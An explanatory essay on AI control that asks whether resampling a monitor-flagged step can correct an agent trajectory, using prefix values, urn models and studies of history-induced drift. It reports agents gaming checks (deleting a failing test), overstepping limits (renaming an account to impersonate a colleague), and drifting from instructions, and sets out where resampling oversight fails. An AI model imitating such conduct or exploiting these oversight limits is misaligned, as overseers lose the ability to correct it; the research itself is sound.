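# Whether resampling a suspicious step can undo a committed agent trajectory

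## What is kept and what is redrawn when one step is sampled again

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a web browser or a command line. Its trajectory is the whole run, including the task, every step the agent takes and everything the tools return. Sometimes a monitor, which may be a person, a rule or another model, flags a step as suspicious. The simplest correction is resampling, which means discarding the flagged step and having the same model produce another from the same point. AI safety researchers have proposed resampling or rewriting flagged actions before they run. But resampling keeps every earlier step, and those steps may already have determined most of what follows.

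### The loop and the history

A language model by itself only produces text. In the pattern behind most current agents, which goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), the model writes some reasoning and then an action. The surrounding software carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the contents of a file, a web page or an error message. One round of this is a step. Yao and colleagues point out that a piece of reasoning does nothing to the outside world and brings back no observation. It only joins the text that the model reads next, so a wrong idea, once written down, is part of the input to every later step.

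*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, builds its prompts. Whenever the model calls a tool, the software runs it, appends the model's reasoning, the call and the tool's output to the existing prompt, and sends the result back to the model, so each old prompt is an exact prefix of the new one. This growing record of everything in the trajectory up to a given step is the history. When the history gets too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter list of items that represents what has happened so far, so a belief from early in the run can persist after the sentence that first expressed it is gone. The tool calls also change files on the user's machine, and those changes are outside the history.

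When the model writes, its output for each next token (a word or piece of a word) becomes a probability distribution over the candidates, and the software draws one at random. This is what "sampling" means in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how evenly the probability is spread. A token with raw score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T). A high temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. Resampling is useful only because two draws from the same history can differ when the temperature is above zero.

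In practice, draws differ even at temperature 0, because rounding errors and the way servers batch requests introduce some randomness. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, and found that repeated runs on the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the text. For one model, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1.0 and at token 56 at temperature 0.

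One of their cases shows how a small difference grows. Two temperature-0 runs on an issue in the Django web framework produced identical reasoning for 93 tokens. Then the agent planned to search for a particular class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and put its patch in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right spot and solved the task. The difference in wording mattered mainly because it led to a different first command and so to a different observation, after which the two runs had different histories.

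### Four operations on a suspicious run

In a hypothetical case, a coding agent has to repair a billing program that fails one test. The fault is in a rounding function, but at step 6 the agent reads a file and concludes that the tax table is wrong. At step 20 it edits the tax code on that basis. The test still fails, and at step 30 the agent deletes it. A monitor flags the deletion. The overseer (whoever is responsible for the run) now has four options.

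| Operation | Flagged step | Earlier history | Stored notes | Outside environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Goes; the same model draws another | Stays word for word | Stay | Stays as it is, with any effects of steps that have already run |
| Editing | Gives way to, or gains, text or an action that the overseer supplies or selects | Stays, unless the overseer edits there too | Stay, unless the overseer edits them | Stays as it is, with any effects of steps that have already run |
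| Rollback | Goes, with every step after the chosen point | Stays up to the chosen point | Depend on the system | Returns to the earlier state where possible |
| Restart | Goes, with every other step | Goes; only the task remains | Stay unless someone clears them | Stays unless someone resets it |

People often call both resampling and restarting "trying again", but they are very different experiments. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a tool to separate them in *Repair or Resample?*. It records every model response and tool result in a run. To replay the run, it restarts the system and feeds back the recorded responses and results one by one, checking that each request matches the record, until it reaches a chosen step. From there, the model and tools run live. The history before that step is therefore identical to the original, and any later change comes from the intervention, a new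 sample, or the environment.

Two of their replays show what resampling a step changes and what it leaves the same. In one, three attempts started from identical histories and produced three different answers, but the agent's observations still supported none of them. In the other, Wikipedia's server had responded normally in the original run but refused the request in the replay, so both the observation and the model's text changed.

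Restarting, by contrast, puts the good steps at risk too. When Luan and colleagues reran 54 successful runs three times each, 85 of the 162 new attempts failed. On 536 failed runs, up to three restarts repaired 6.90%, while a single replay with a repair instruction at a suspicious step repaired 20.15%. However, the instruction makes that replay an edit rather than a plain redraw, and the experiment does not separate the benefit of the instruction from the benefit of choosing the right step.

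Editing a step, unlike plain resampling, adds something the model did not produce by itself. *Answer Engineering* (2026) describes three ways to edit text the model is still writing: replacing a passage already written, backing up a little and choosing among several continuations, and inserting a statement required by a rule. Yao and colleagues had already noted that a person can correct an agent by editing its thoughts. In the billing case, the overseer could replace the deletion with a line such as "check whether the tax table is really at fault".

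Rollback and restart usually carry something over from the first attempt, because designers want the second to benefit from it. The rollback tool in *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) returns the agent to an earlier state with a lesson about what went wrong. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the history and the environment and adds a memory of previous attempts. Carrying information over can also do harm. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) reports that long text summaries of a failed run tied the new run to the old faulty reasoning. It instead offered the old code edits as a removable patch, switched off at the start, which the agent could inspect and apply or ignore. This worked better than restarting from scratch.

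The table has a notes column for a similar reason. Many agents write notes to storage outside the model's input, which Anthropic recommends as a way to track progress across sessions. If the billing agent wrote "cause: tax table" in such a file at step 7, the line is still there after step 30 is redrawn. It also remains after a restart unless someone deletes it, so the new run may start with the old diagnosis.

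### Prefix value and commitment

How much can a redraw of step 30 achieve? The answer needs a measure of how a run is going before it ends. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, define the prefix value of a history hₜ, the history after t steps, as

V(hₜ) = Pr(the run ends acceptably | the same agent continues from hₜ with its remaining steps).

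In the billing case, an acceptable end is a working program with its tests intact. The prefix value depends on the agent and its budget. A stronger model that took over at step 29 might well find the rounding fault, so its prefix value from the same history would be higher.

Suppose V starts at 0.50. It falls to 0.15 after the wrong diagnosis at step 6, to 0.05 after the edit at step 20, and to 0.02 after the deletion at step 30 that set off the alarm, and it stays level in between. The three drops are 0.35, 0.10 and 0.03. These figures are invented, like the rest of the case, but a large early drop also occurs in real runs. Shen and colleagues restarted one coding agent 32 times each from just before and just after its own step 6, a harmless file search in which it turned to the wrong part of the code. Successes fell from 9 to 0.

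A trajectory is committed when its history makes one outcome, good or bad, very probable if the agent continues from there. A run with a prefix value V of 0.98 is therefore committed to success. If the threshold for failure is a prefix value below 0.10, the billing agent's run is committed from step 20, ten steps before the monitor flagged it.

The limit on resampling now follows from the definition. Before step 30 the agent could have taken many different next steps s, each with its own probability and its own prospects. The prefix value just before is their average:

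V(h₂₉) = Σ P(s | h₂₉) × V(h₂₉, s).

Resampling draws a new s from the same probabilities P(s | h₂₉), so the average result is V(h₂₉), about 0.05. On average, the overseer recovers the 0.03 lost to the deletion but not the 0.45 lost at steps 6 and 20, because resampling leaves those steps in place.

A single redraw can raise V well above 0.05 if it revises the diagnosis, but the 0.05 average already includes such draws. Suppose 6 draws in 100 make the agent doubt the tax table and bring V back to 0.50, while the other 94 leave it at 0.02. The average is then 0.06 × 0.50 + 0.94 × 0.02, or about 0.05.

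Two procedures that look like resampling can beat the average by filtering the draws. In the first, the overseer redraws until the monitor raises no flag, which excludes the flagged kind of step. If half of all draws at this point delete the test, the remaining half have an average value of about 0.08. In the second, the overseer takes ten draws and picks one that questions the diagnosis, if there is one. Each draw has a 6% chance of questioning it, so at least one of the ten does so 46% of the time, and the expected success rises to about 0.24. But selecting a step is a form of editing, and it works only if the overseer can tell that the diagnosis should be questioned. A monitor's flag on a deleted test does not necessarily show that.

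Early evidence suggests that agents may not reliably revise such a belief unprompted. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 of them, the system responded after the fault, usually with a retry or a new plan. None of these responses fully removed the faulty belief or state, and only 4 removed part of it. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the belief behind it. A language model labeled the runs, no human checked its labels, and the sample contains only runs that failed in the end, so we can learn little from the figures about how often agents recover.

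By the same arithmetic, going back to just before step 20 would return the billing agent to about 0.15, and going back to just before step 6 would return it to about 0.50. A restart would also return it to about 0.50. These estimates assume that the files are restored too and that enough steps remain.

### Three meanings of "undo"

The claim that a correction undid a suspicious step can mean that the suspicious content is gone, that the final outcome changed, or that the step's effects on the world were reversed. One of these can easily happen without the others.

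If the monitor catches the deletion before it runs, a redraw that leaves the test alone removes the suspicious content, and there are no effects to reverse. The program still ends up broken about 95 times in 100. The redraw is a success if the overseer only wanted to protect the test, but if they took the deletion as a sign that the whole run had gone wrong, it removes that sign and lets the run continue.

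If the deletion has already run, removing it from the history does not bring the file back. The rewind menu in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, lets a user restore the conversation alone, the code alone, or both. Restoring only the code leaves the model reading about edits that no longer exist on disk. Rewinding files in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents also leaves the conversation unchanged. Neither tool reliably reverses changes made through shell commands, so if the billing agent removed the test with an ordinary delete command, a rewind might not recover it.

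A restart can also change the outcome without fixing the original error. Luan and colleagues describe a task that asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. Neither the original run nor the restart obtained the weather records. The restarted agent acknowledged that it was relying on general historical patterns and answered 30%, which the automatic grader accepted.

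The hardest limit on resampling is that some effects on the world can't be undone. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) observe in *Revisable by Design* that software can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point, but can only partly reverse the agent's effects on the world. Creating a file can be exactly reversed, a sent email can at best be corrected, and a settled payment may allow neither. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated company where an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code. The agent renamed the account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and waited 81 turns for a reply. Cutting its history back to before the renaming would have left the account with its new name.

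## Urn processes: how early draws fix later ones, and what changing one draw does

Economists call a process path dependent when its later course or final outcome depends on what happened earlier. Their best-known example is the layout of the typewriter keyboard, and their usual model is an urn to which someone keeps adding colored balls. An urn is far simpler than an AI agent, so a reader can work out by hand how changing a single draw affects the rest of the run.

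### Keyboards and competing technologies

In 1867 Christopher Sholes applied for a patent on a typewriter whose typebars jammed when the typist struck keys in quick succession. He spent years rearranging the keys to reduce the jams, and in 1873 mechanics at Remington arrived at something close to today's QWERTY. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, stresses how weak the layout's position still was at the start of the 1880s, when the United States had perhaps 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival designs without typebars did not need the layout, and some had a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. By the mid-1890s the industry was moving to QWERTY anyway.

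David attributes QWERTY's dominance to touch typing, which appeared in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Employers wanted machines that typists could already use, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had, so each choice of QWERTY made the next one more likely. Retraining typists was becoming more expensive while changing the keys on a machine was becoming cheaper, so manufacturers adapted to typists. David compares the process to an urn in which every draw of a color adds another ball of that color, so chance affects the outcome most in the early draws.

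Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, built a model with an identifiable moment of lock-in. Customers arrive in random order and choose technology A or technology B. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but each technology also becomes more attractive with every earlier adopter. Suppose, for illustration, that the natural preference is worth 4 units and each earlier adopter adds 1 unit. Someone who prefers B will then buy A once A is five customers ahead. From that point everybody buys A, so its lead keeps growing.

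Before that point the lead goes up or down by one with equal probability, as in a coin-tossing game that ends when one player is five ahead. If A leads by three, it wins the market eight times in ten. Changing one past purchase from A to B cuts the lead to one and A's chance to six in ten. If A leads by fifty, the same change does not affect A's chance of winning. The order of arrival also matters. If five customers prefer A and five prefer B, each technology makes five sales when they alternate, but A makes all ten when the five who prefer it come first.

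*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), the published version of the model, concludes that ordinary taxes and subsidies cannot easily dislodge a technology once the market has locked in. If popularity instead makes a technology less attractive, for instance by raising the price of materials, a lead tends to shrink and the effects of the random order in which adopters arrive average out. *Increasing returns, path dependence, and the study of politics* (Pierson, 2000) brought the idea of increasing returns into political science, with the same emphasis on timing and on courses of action that become almost impossible to reverse.

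### Persistence, harm and order

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, question whether such lock-ins do much damage. They argue that "path dependence" covers three claims of very different strength. An early choice may persist and do no harm, as when somebody parts their hair on the left for life. It may turn out badly in a way nobody could have foreseen. Or people may have passed up a better alternative that they knew about and could have taken at a net benefit. Only this last kind, which they call third-degree path dependence, is an error that somebody could have remedied.

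Liebowitz and Margolis think economists have mostly shown the harmless kinds of path dependence and then assumed the harmful one. David repeated a claim, based on US Navy experiments, that switching a typist to the rival Dvorak keyboard would pay for itself within ten days. Liebowitz and Margolis consider the keyboard case highly problematic. In their 1998 encyclopedia entry, *Path Dependence*, they find no empirical support for harmful lock-in in private markets.

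Part of their argument applies only to markets, where people who lose from a bad standard have a reason to organize a switch to a better one. Their test applies more widely. Showing that an early event had lasting effects does not show that a correction was available or worth making. In the invented billing case, the overseer who learns at step 30 that the diagnosis at step 6 was wrong may have had no way to know it at step 6.

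*Path Dependence* (Page, 2006) makes two further distinctions. One is whether the order of past events matters or only how many there were of each kind. Page calls the latter "phat dependence", an anagram of "path" that signals that the order is irrelevant. The other is whether history affects only the next outcome or also the long-run distribution of outcomes. For example, men in early Stuart England took turns holding elected office, so the next holder depended on the previous ones, but in the long run each held the seat about equally often.

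In one of Page's urns, the order of draws can determine which colors remain possible. The urn starts with one white ball (W) and one black ball (B). Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back until the same color comes up three times in a row, then removes the ball of the other color. The sequences WWBW and BWWW each contain three whites and one black, but both colors are still possible after WWBW, whereas every draw after BWWW is white. Redrawing the last ball of BWWW gives black an even chance, but only if someone first puts the black ball back in the urn.

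### The Pólya urn

The classic model, the Pólya urn, also starts with one white ball and one black. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another ball of the same color. After n draws of which w were white, the urn holds w + 1 white balls among n + 2, so

Pr(next ball is white) = (w + 1)/(n + 2).

The order of the draws doesn't affect the probability of a sequence. Three white draws followed by a black one have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × 1/5 = 1/20. A black draw followed by three white ones has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 × 3/5, which is also 1/20, because the denominators are the same and the numerators are only reordered. In general, a particular sequence of n draws, w of them white, has probability w!(n − w)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(w!(n − w)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing exactly w whites is 1/(n + 1) for every w from 0 to n. Before the first draw,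 the long-run share of white is therefore equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The share does settle down in any one run. One urn may end up at 80% white and another at 37%, and the early draws largely determine which. The probabilities for the final share after n draws follow from the two facts just derived. If the long-run white share is going to be x, and all orders are equally likely, then a long run opens with a given sequence of w white and n − w black draws with probability xʷ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʷ. All values of x started out equally likely, so after those draws each x has a weight proportional to that expression. Statisticians call this the Beta(w + 1, n − w + 1) distribution. Its mean is (w + 1)/(n + 2), the same as the probability that the next ball is white. (A coin with a fixed but unknown bias would produce sequences with exactly the same probabilities.)

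After n draws, changing one of them from white to black and keeping the others lowers the expected long-run share of white by 1/(n + 2), which is 1/6 after 4 draws and 1/100 after 98. The drop is the same whichever white draw is changed. Redrawing everything after the changed draw can have a much larger effect. The expected share is 2/3 after a white first draw and 1/3 after a black one, so changing the first draw and redrawing the rest moves the expected share by 1/3, however many balls the urn held by then.

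After four white draws in a row, the probability density of white's long-run share x is proportional to x⁴, and the chance that this share is below half is (1/2)⁵, or 1/32. Undoing a white draw doubles that chance, so it rises to 1/8 after going back to two white draws and to 1/2 after going back to the start.

If an acceptable ending is one in which white finishes below half, these chances are prefix values. With the threshold of 0.10 from the billing example, the urn is committed from the third white draw, when the value falls to 1/16. That draw would look ordinary to a person watching, because the urn was already three-quarters white.

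### Urn functions and their crossings

In the Pólya urn, the probability that the next ball is white equals the current share of white. Other processes need other rules. The urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth allows any rule of the form "if the share is x, the next ball is white with probability π(x)". Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews its theory and calls π the urn function. If the urn holds n balls, the expected change in the share at the next draw is

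(π(x) − x)/(n + 1).

Plotting π(x) with the diagonal y = x shows where the share of white can settle. The share tends to rise where the curve is above the diagonal and fall where it is below, so it can settle only where the two meet. A crossing is attracting if the curve passes from above to below as x increases, because a share slightly too low tends to rise and one slightly too high tends to fall. If the curve passes from below to above, small deviations tend to grow and the crossing is repelling. Points where the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, and the end points 0 and 1, need separate treatment.

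For the Pólya urn, the curve is the diagonal, so no share attracts or repels. If each draw instead adds a ball of the color that was not drawn, the rule is π(x) = 1 − x, which crosses the diagonal only at one half, and that crossing is attracting. An early run of white balls then changes the next few draws but does not affect the long-run share.

The effect of changing one draw therefore depends on the urn's current share. It fades near an attracting crossing, lasts on the Pólya diagonal, and tends to grow near a repelling crossing, where it may decide which way the whole run goes. Because each draw's effect on the share is divided by n + 1, one ball moves the share much more in a small urn than in a large one, so most of the randomness in the outcome comes from early draws.

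Franchini discusses a market with two products in which each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers what they bought. The new customer buys the majority's choice with probability p and otherwise buys the other product. If p is below 5/6, the two products end up with equal shares of the market. Above 5/6, an equal split is unstable, and the market settles at one of two uneven splits. At p = 0.9, one product ends up with about 85% of the market and the other with about 15%.

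In this example, a small change in the rule can reopen a market that looked settled. If customers who follow the majority 90% of the time start to do so only 80% of the time, the leader's advantage gradually disappears. At p = 0.9, the losing product still accounts for about 15% of all sales indefinitely, so an occasional draw of the losing color is not evidence that the run is turning around.

### Feedback stronger than proportional

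In a common family of urns, the odds of each color grow as its count raised to a power q. With W white balls and B black ones,

Pr(next ball is white) = W^q/(W^q + B^q).

At q = 1 this is the Pólya urn. With q below 1, the leading color is still more likely to be drawn, but its advantage is less than proportional to its lead in balls. The urn function then has an attracting crossing at one half, and the colors even out. With q above 1, the advantage is more than proportional. The crossing at one half is then repelling, and one color's share approaches 1 while the other's approaches 0. Franchini cites a model of a recommendation system with one user and two items that follows this rule. When q is below 1, clicks end up evenly divided, and when it is above 1, the user eventually clicks on only one item.

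If an urn holds four white balls and one black, the next ball is white with probability 2/3 at q = 1/2, 4/5 at q = 1, and 16/17 at q = 2.

The difference is larger in later draws. At q = 1, the chance that the next m draws are all white is 4/5 × 5/6 × 6/7 and so on, or 4/(4 + m). This approaches zero as m grows, so black is certain to come up again. At q = 2, the product is 16/17 × 25/26 × 36/37 and so on. Its factors approach 1 so quickly that the product converges to about 0.76, which means black never comes up again in roughly three runs out of four.

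With q = 2, much of this happens immediately. Starting from one ball of each color, there is a 54% chance that every later draw has the same color as the first. By contrast, a Pólya urn can contain mostly white balls and still keep producing black ones forever. An observer who sees only a long run of white balls could be looking at either kind of urn.

### Redrawing a ball, swapping a ball, changing the rule

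Suppose the urn holds four white balls and one black, and an overseer wants black to win. The overseer can resample by taking out the latest white ball and drawing again, edit by swapping a white ball for a black one, roll back by taking out the two latest balls and continuing from there, or restart from one ball of each color. The table gives black's chance of ending ahead after each intervention. At q = 2, ending ahead means that every draw is black from some point on.

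| What the overseer does | Urn before the next free draw | Black's chance at q = 1 | Black's chance at q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 white, 1 black | 6% | 0.4% |
| Redraws the latest ball | 3 white, 1 black | 13% | 2.4% |
| Rolls back two draws | 2 white, 1 black | 25% | 12% |
| Swaps one white ball for a black one | 3 white, 2 black | 31% | 20% |
| Restarts | 1 white, 1 black | 50% | 50% |

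The q = 1 figures come from the Beta distribution. The q = 2 figures come from repeatedly averaging over every possible next draw until the urns are so large that the winner is no longer in doubt.

At q = 2, a redraw raises black's chance more than fivefold, but only to 2.4%, because the new ball is white nine times in ten. The swap does better than going back two draws in both columns, but like any edit, it works only if the overseer knows what to put in.

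A swap also has less effect as the history grows. After 18 white draws in a row in a Pólya urn, exchanging one white ball for a black one raises black's chance of ending ahead twentyfold, but only to about 1 in 26,000. By that stage, only removing many balls or changing the urn's rules makes a practical difference.

Changing the urn function doesn't alter any past draws. If the overseer of the urn with four white balls and one black lowers q from 2 to 1/2, the long-run share of white becomes one half, whatever the first draws were. The next ball is still white two times in three, so at first little seems to have changed. The new rule also has to stay in force long enough to shrink white's lead. If q returns to 2 after only a few draws, the old rule applies again to whatever lead white still has.

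A single redraw barely moves a Pólya urn, but redrawing as a standing policy changes the urn's rule and decides the outcome. If a monitor flags every white ball and an overseer redraws each flagged ball once and accepts the result, a white ball is added only when both draws are white. The Pólya rule π(x) = x then becomes π(x) = x². Since x² is less than x everywhere between 0 and 1, the share of white tends to zero.

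The policy is much weaker against strong feedback. With q = 2, four white balls and one black, the next ball added is still white with probability (16/17)², or 0.89. Black is never added again in 57% of runs, compared with 76% without the policy. The repelling crossing moves from 50% white to about 69% white, so an urn that is 60% white when the policy begins will tend to recover, while one that is already 80% white will tend to keep getting whiter. The point at which an overseer starts redrawing therefore matters, even if they continue indefinitely.

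### Filtering what enters the urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) uses an urn to model the software police departments use to predict where crime will occur from records of past incidents. The model city has two regions, A and B, and one officer. Each ball in the urn represents a recorded incident and is colored by region. Each day the officer draws a ball and goes to the region of that color. If the officer sees a crime there, a ball of the same color is added to the urn. The officer does not see crimes in the other region that day.

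If both regions have the same crime rate, this is a Pólya urn that runs slowly. The long-run belief about where crime happens is then a random draw from a Beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of balls, so the officer could patrol forever without learning that the crime rates are equal.

If the rates differ even slightly, the officer in the limit visits only the area with the higher rate. With a 10% chance of seeing a crime on a visit to A and an 11% chance in B, the urn fills up with B balls. This happens because the urn function, which gives the probability that the next ball added is an A ball, is always below A's current share. When that share is x, the probability is 10x/(10x + 11(1 − x)), which is less than x for every x between 0 and 1. At x = 1/2, for example, it is 48%.

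Early draws did not cause this lock-in. Every run ends in B, so redrawing the first ball or restarting the whole process would not change the outcome. Page interprets the early car market similarly. Steam, electric and gasoline cars all benefited from growing adoption, but gasoline had so much more to gain that it would probably have won nearly every time. If restarts keep producing the same bad outcome, the cause is more likely to be the rule than the earlier draws.

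Ensign and colleagues propose filtering what enters the urn. After the officer records a crime, someone draws a second ball, and the record goes in only if that ball has the other color. If the officer spends 90% of days in A, the filter discards 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B. An A record goes in with probability x × 10% × (1 − x), and a B record with probability (1 − x) × 11% × x. Both contain the factors x and 1 − x, which cancel, so the next ball added is an A ball with probability 10/21, or 48%, at every x. The new urn function is a flat line with one attracting crossing, at the correct ratio. The filter requires knowing how likely the officer was to visit each region, but not the true crime rates.

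Simulations with data from Oakland, California, tested the filter. The urn began with 609 balls for the region with the most recorded incidents and 379 for the region with the second most, and each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Based on estimated drug use, the top region should have received 56.7% of the patrols. Without the filter, every patrol eventually went there. With the filter, the region's share settled around 56.7%. Adding incidents reported by residents to the urn reduced the error without the filter but did not eliminate it.

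The filter also improved simulations of PredPol, a commercial policing program, without changing the program. Predictions had fluctuated wildly from run to run, but with the filter they fluctuated around the correct ratio, though they were still noisy. These results assume that officers and residents report crime at its true rate in every region. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge considerable evidence against this assumption, and that the remedy might fail if it doesn't hold.

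Filtering also corrects the urn slowly. If the two crime rates are equal and the officer spends 90% of days in A, only 18% of the recorded crimes get past the filter. Balls added before filtering began also stay until new ones outnumber them or, as in the simulations, they disappear with age.

Franchini describes a similar filter for a growing memory in which stored errors make new errors more likely. In an invented example, a new item is wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.6x, where x is the share of stored items that are already wrong. Without the filter, the memory ends up 25% wrong. A filter that rejects half of the wrong items and none of the correct ones lowers this to about 8%. The share falls by more than half because fewer stored errors also lead to fewer new ones. But the filter does not remove errors already stored. If it starts when the memory holds 100 items, 25 of them wrong, about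 19% of the memory is wrong at 200 items and 12% at 1,000.

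## Whether agent trajectories behave like urns

An agent that keeps acting on a wrong diagnosis may be behaving like an urn filling up with white balls, with each step making similar later steps more likely. Alternatively, the model may already favor that diagnosis on this kind of task, and the early steps merely reflect that tendency. Going back to an earlier step helps far more in the first case than in the second, but watching the agent work is not enough to tell which is happening.

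### An urn and a coin that produce the same sequences

Suppose somebody picks a coin with one white side and one black side. Its chance x of landing white is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and it never changes. For a particular sequence with w whites in n flips, averaging the probability over all values of x gives

∫₀¹ xʷ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ʷ dx = w!(n − w)!/(n + 1)!

This is the same probability as for the Pólya urn, so if each recorded sequence comes from a fresh urn or a freshly picked coin, we can't tell which it was, however many sequences we record.

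After one white result, the next is white with probability 2/3 in both cases. For the urn, this is because a white ball was added. The coin hasn't changed, but landing white is evidence that it favors white.

The urn and the coin behave differently when the first result is forced. If an experimenter adds a white ball to the urn, the next draw is white with probability 2/3. Laying the coin on the table white side up gives no evidence about its bias, so the next flip is still white with probability 1/2. *Do Finetti* (2024) studies how such interventions affect data whose order does not change its probability, and includes a causal version of the Pólya urn.

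| What the experimenter does | Next result is white: urn | Next result is white: coin |
|---|---|---|
| Watches one white result | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Forces the first result to be white | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Watches four white results, then goes back to the start | 1/2 | 5/6 |

Only the last row matters to an overseer. Going back to the start removes the four added balls from the urn, but it doesn't change the coin, which has already landed white four times in a row. The chance that white's share ends up below half therefore rises from 1/32 to 1/2 for the urn but stays at 1/32 for the coin.

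In the billing case, the agent may have blamed the tax table at step 6 because of a file it happened to open at step 5. Rolling back to before step 5 then gives it a real chance of reaching a different diagnosis. But if the model blames the tax code in nineteen out of twenty attempts at this bug, a rollback or a restart will usually lead to the same diagnosis, and the overseer would have to change the instructions, the tools or the model.

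Running the same model on the same task several times provides a partial test. If the runs reach different outcomes, a fixed tendency cannot fully explain them. If they all reach the same outcome, as in the policing example, a restart is unlikely to help, whatever the cause.

### How a text predictor can turn a coin into an urn

There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to behave like urns even when their training data does not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch et al., 2021) describes a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's games, which do not mention that the expert knew where the prize was.

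The model then plays by itself. It has no information about where the prize is, so it picks each box half the time. But in every game it was trained on, the chosen box contained the prize. Once its own choice is part of its input, it treats that choice as evidence of where the prize is and predicts a prize with certainty, although the true chance is still one half.

The same mistake can make a model's coin flips behave like draws from an urn. Suppose a model learns to predict flips of many coins with random biases. Its best predictions for a new coin follow the Pólya urn's formula. If the model then writes the flips itself and reads them back, each heads it writes makes heads more likely on the next flip. The result is a Pólya urn, although the training data contained no feedback. Franchini notes that controlled studies of prompting use this predictor.

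Ortega and colleagues propose treating the model's own actions as interventions, which give no evidence about hidden causes, and learning only from their effects. They also point out that the problem shrinks when observations reveal what the model would otherwise have to guess. If an error message names the rounding function, the billing agent has less reason to infer anything from its own earlier edits.

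The argument concerns models that imitate recorded behavior. Developers also train current agents on task success, which could weaken the effect, so researchers have to measure how urn-like a given agent is.

### Continuing from a fixed history

One way to measure this is to fix the beginning of an answer and have the model finish it several times. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (*Well Begun, Half Done*, 2025) did this with reasoning models on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. For each question, they collected four correct and four incorrect answers, kept the first 15% of each, and had the same model write eight continuations of each opening.

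Openings from incorrect answers lowered accuracy by up to 27.5%, and openings from correct answers raised it by up to 20.2%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a bad opening, to encourage the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2%. The effect appeared once the fixed opening made up 15% of the answer and leveled off at about 35%.

The model and the questions were the same for both kinds of opening, so a fixed tendency cannot explain the gap. But besides shifting the odds, a good opening may contain an equation that the model no longer has to find, and a bad one may contain an error that spoils everything calculated from it.

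*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that mostly avoids this problem. The model has a list of five-letter words, each with a number. On each turn it is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so earlier errors did not automatically make later turns incorrect.

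Models with over 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no errors, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Raising that share is very close to adding white balls to an urn by hand, and the effect was what an urn would show. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, while asking it to recheck its earlier work gave mixed results.

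The Qwen3 reasoning models behaved more like the coin. They generate reasoning before each reply, and their context does not include the reasoning from earlier turns. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it did not refer back to those answers.

The difficulty of each step also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that a written counter that goes up by one each turn stays correct where Sinha and colleagues' running total fails. It attributes the difference to the lookup and two-digit addition that the total requires every turn.

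Sinha and colleagues also reviewed annotated failures from three agent benchmarks. They estimated that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (general assistant tasks), 33% on WebShop (simulated shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household) resembled the same effect. Because nobody had altered the history in these runs, it is unclear whether an agent that repeats a useless search does so because the search is already in its history or because it would run that search anyway.

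### Moving a history to another model or prompt

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) transferred a whole agent history from one model to another in *Inherited Goal Drift*. Their agents managed a simulated investment portfolio with instructions to maximize profit, while news and stakeholder messages pushed them toward low-emission companies. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, drifted from its instructions over 30 steps. Newer models showed almost no drift when they ran the whole task themselves.

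Each newer model then took over a drifted GPT-4o-mini run for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Reasoning models resisted it better, but only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to maximizing profit. Since Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash had barely drifted by themselves, the inherited run must have caused their drift here.

However, the inherited run included the portfolio as well as the text. In a related test where the goal changed partway through, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they already held, so some of what persisted was in the environment. The takeover experiment also used a single GPT-4o-mini run, and another run might have been more or less persuasive.

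Menon and colleagues also tested models on their own histories. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, they rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions and left everything else in place. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. The reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably.

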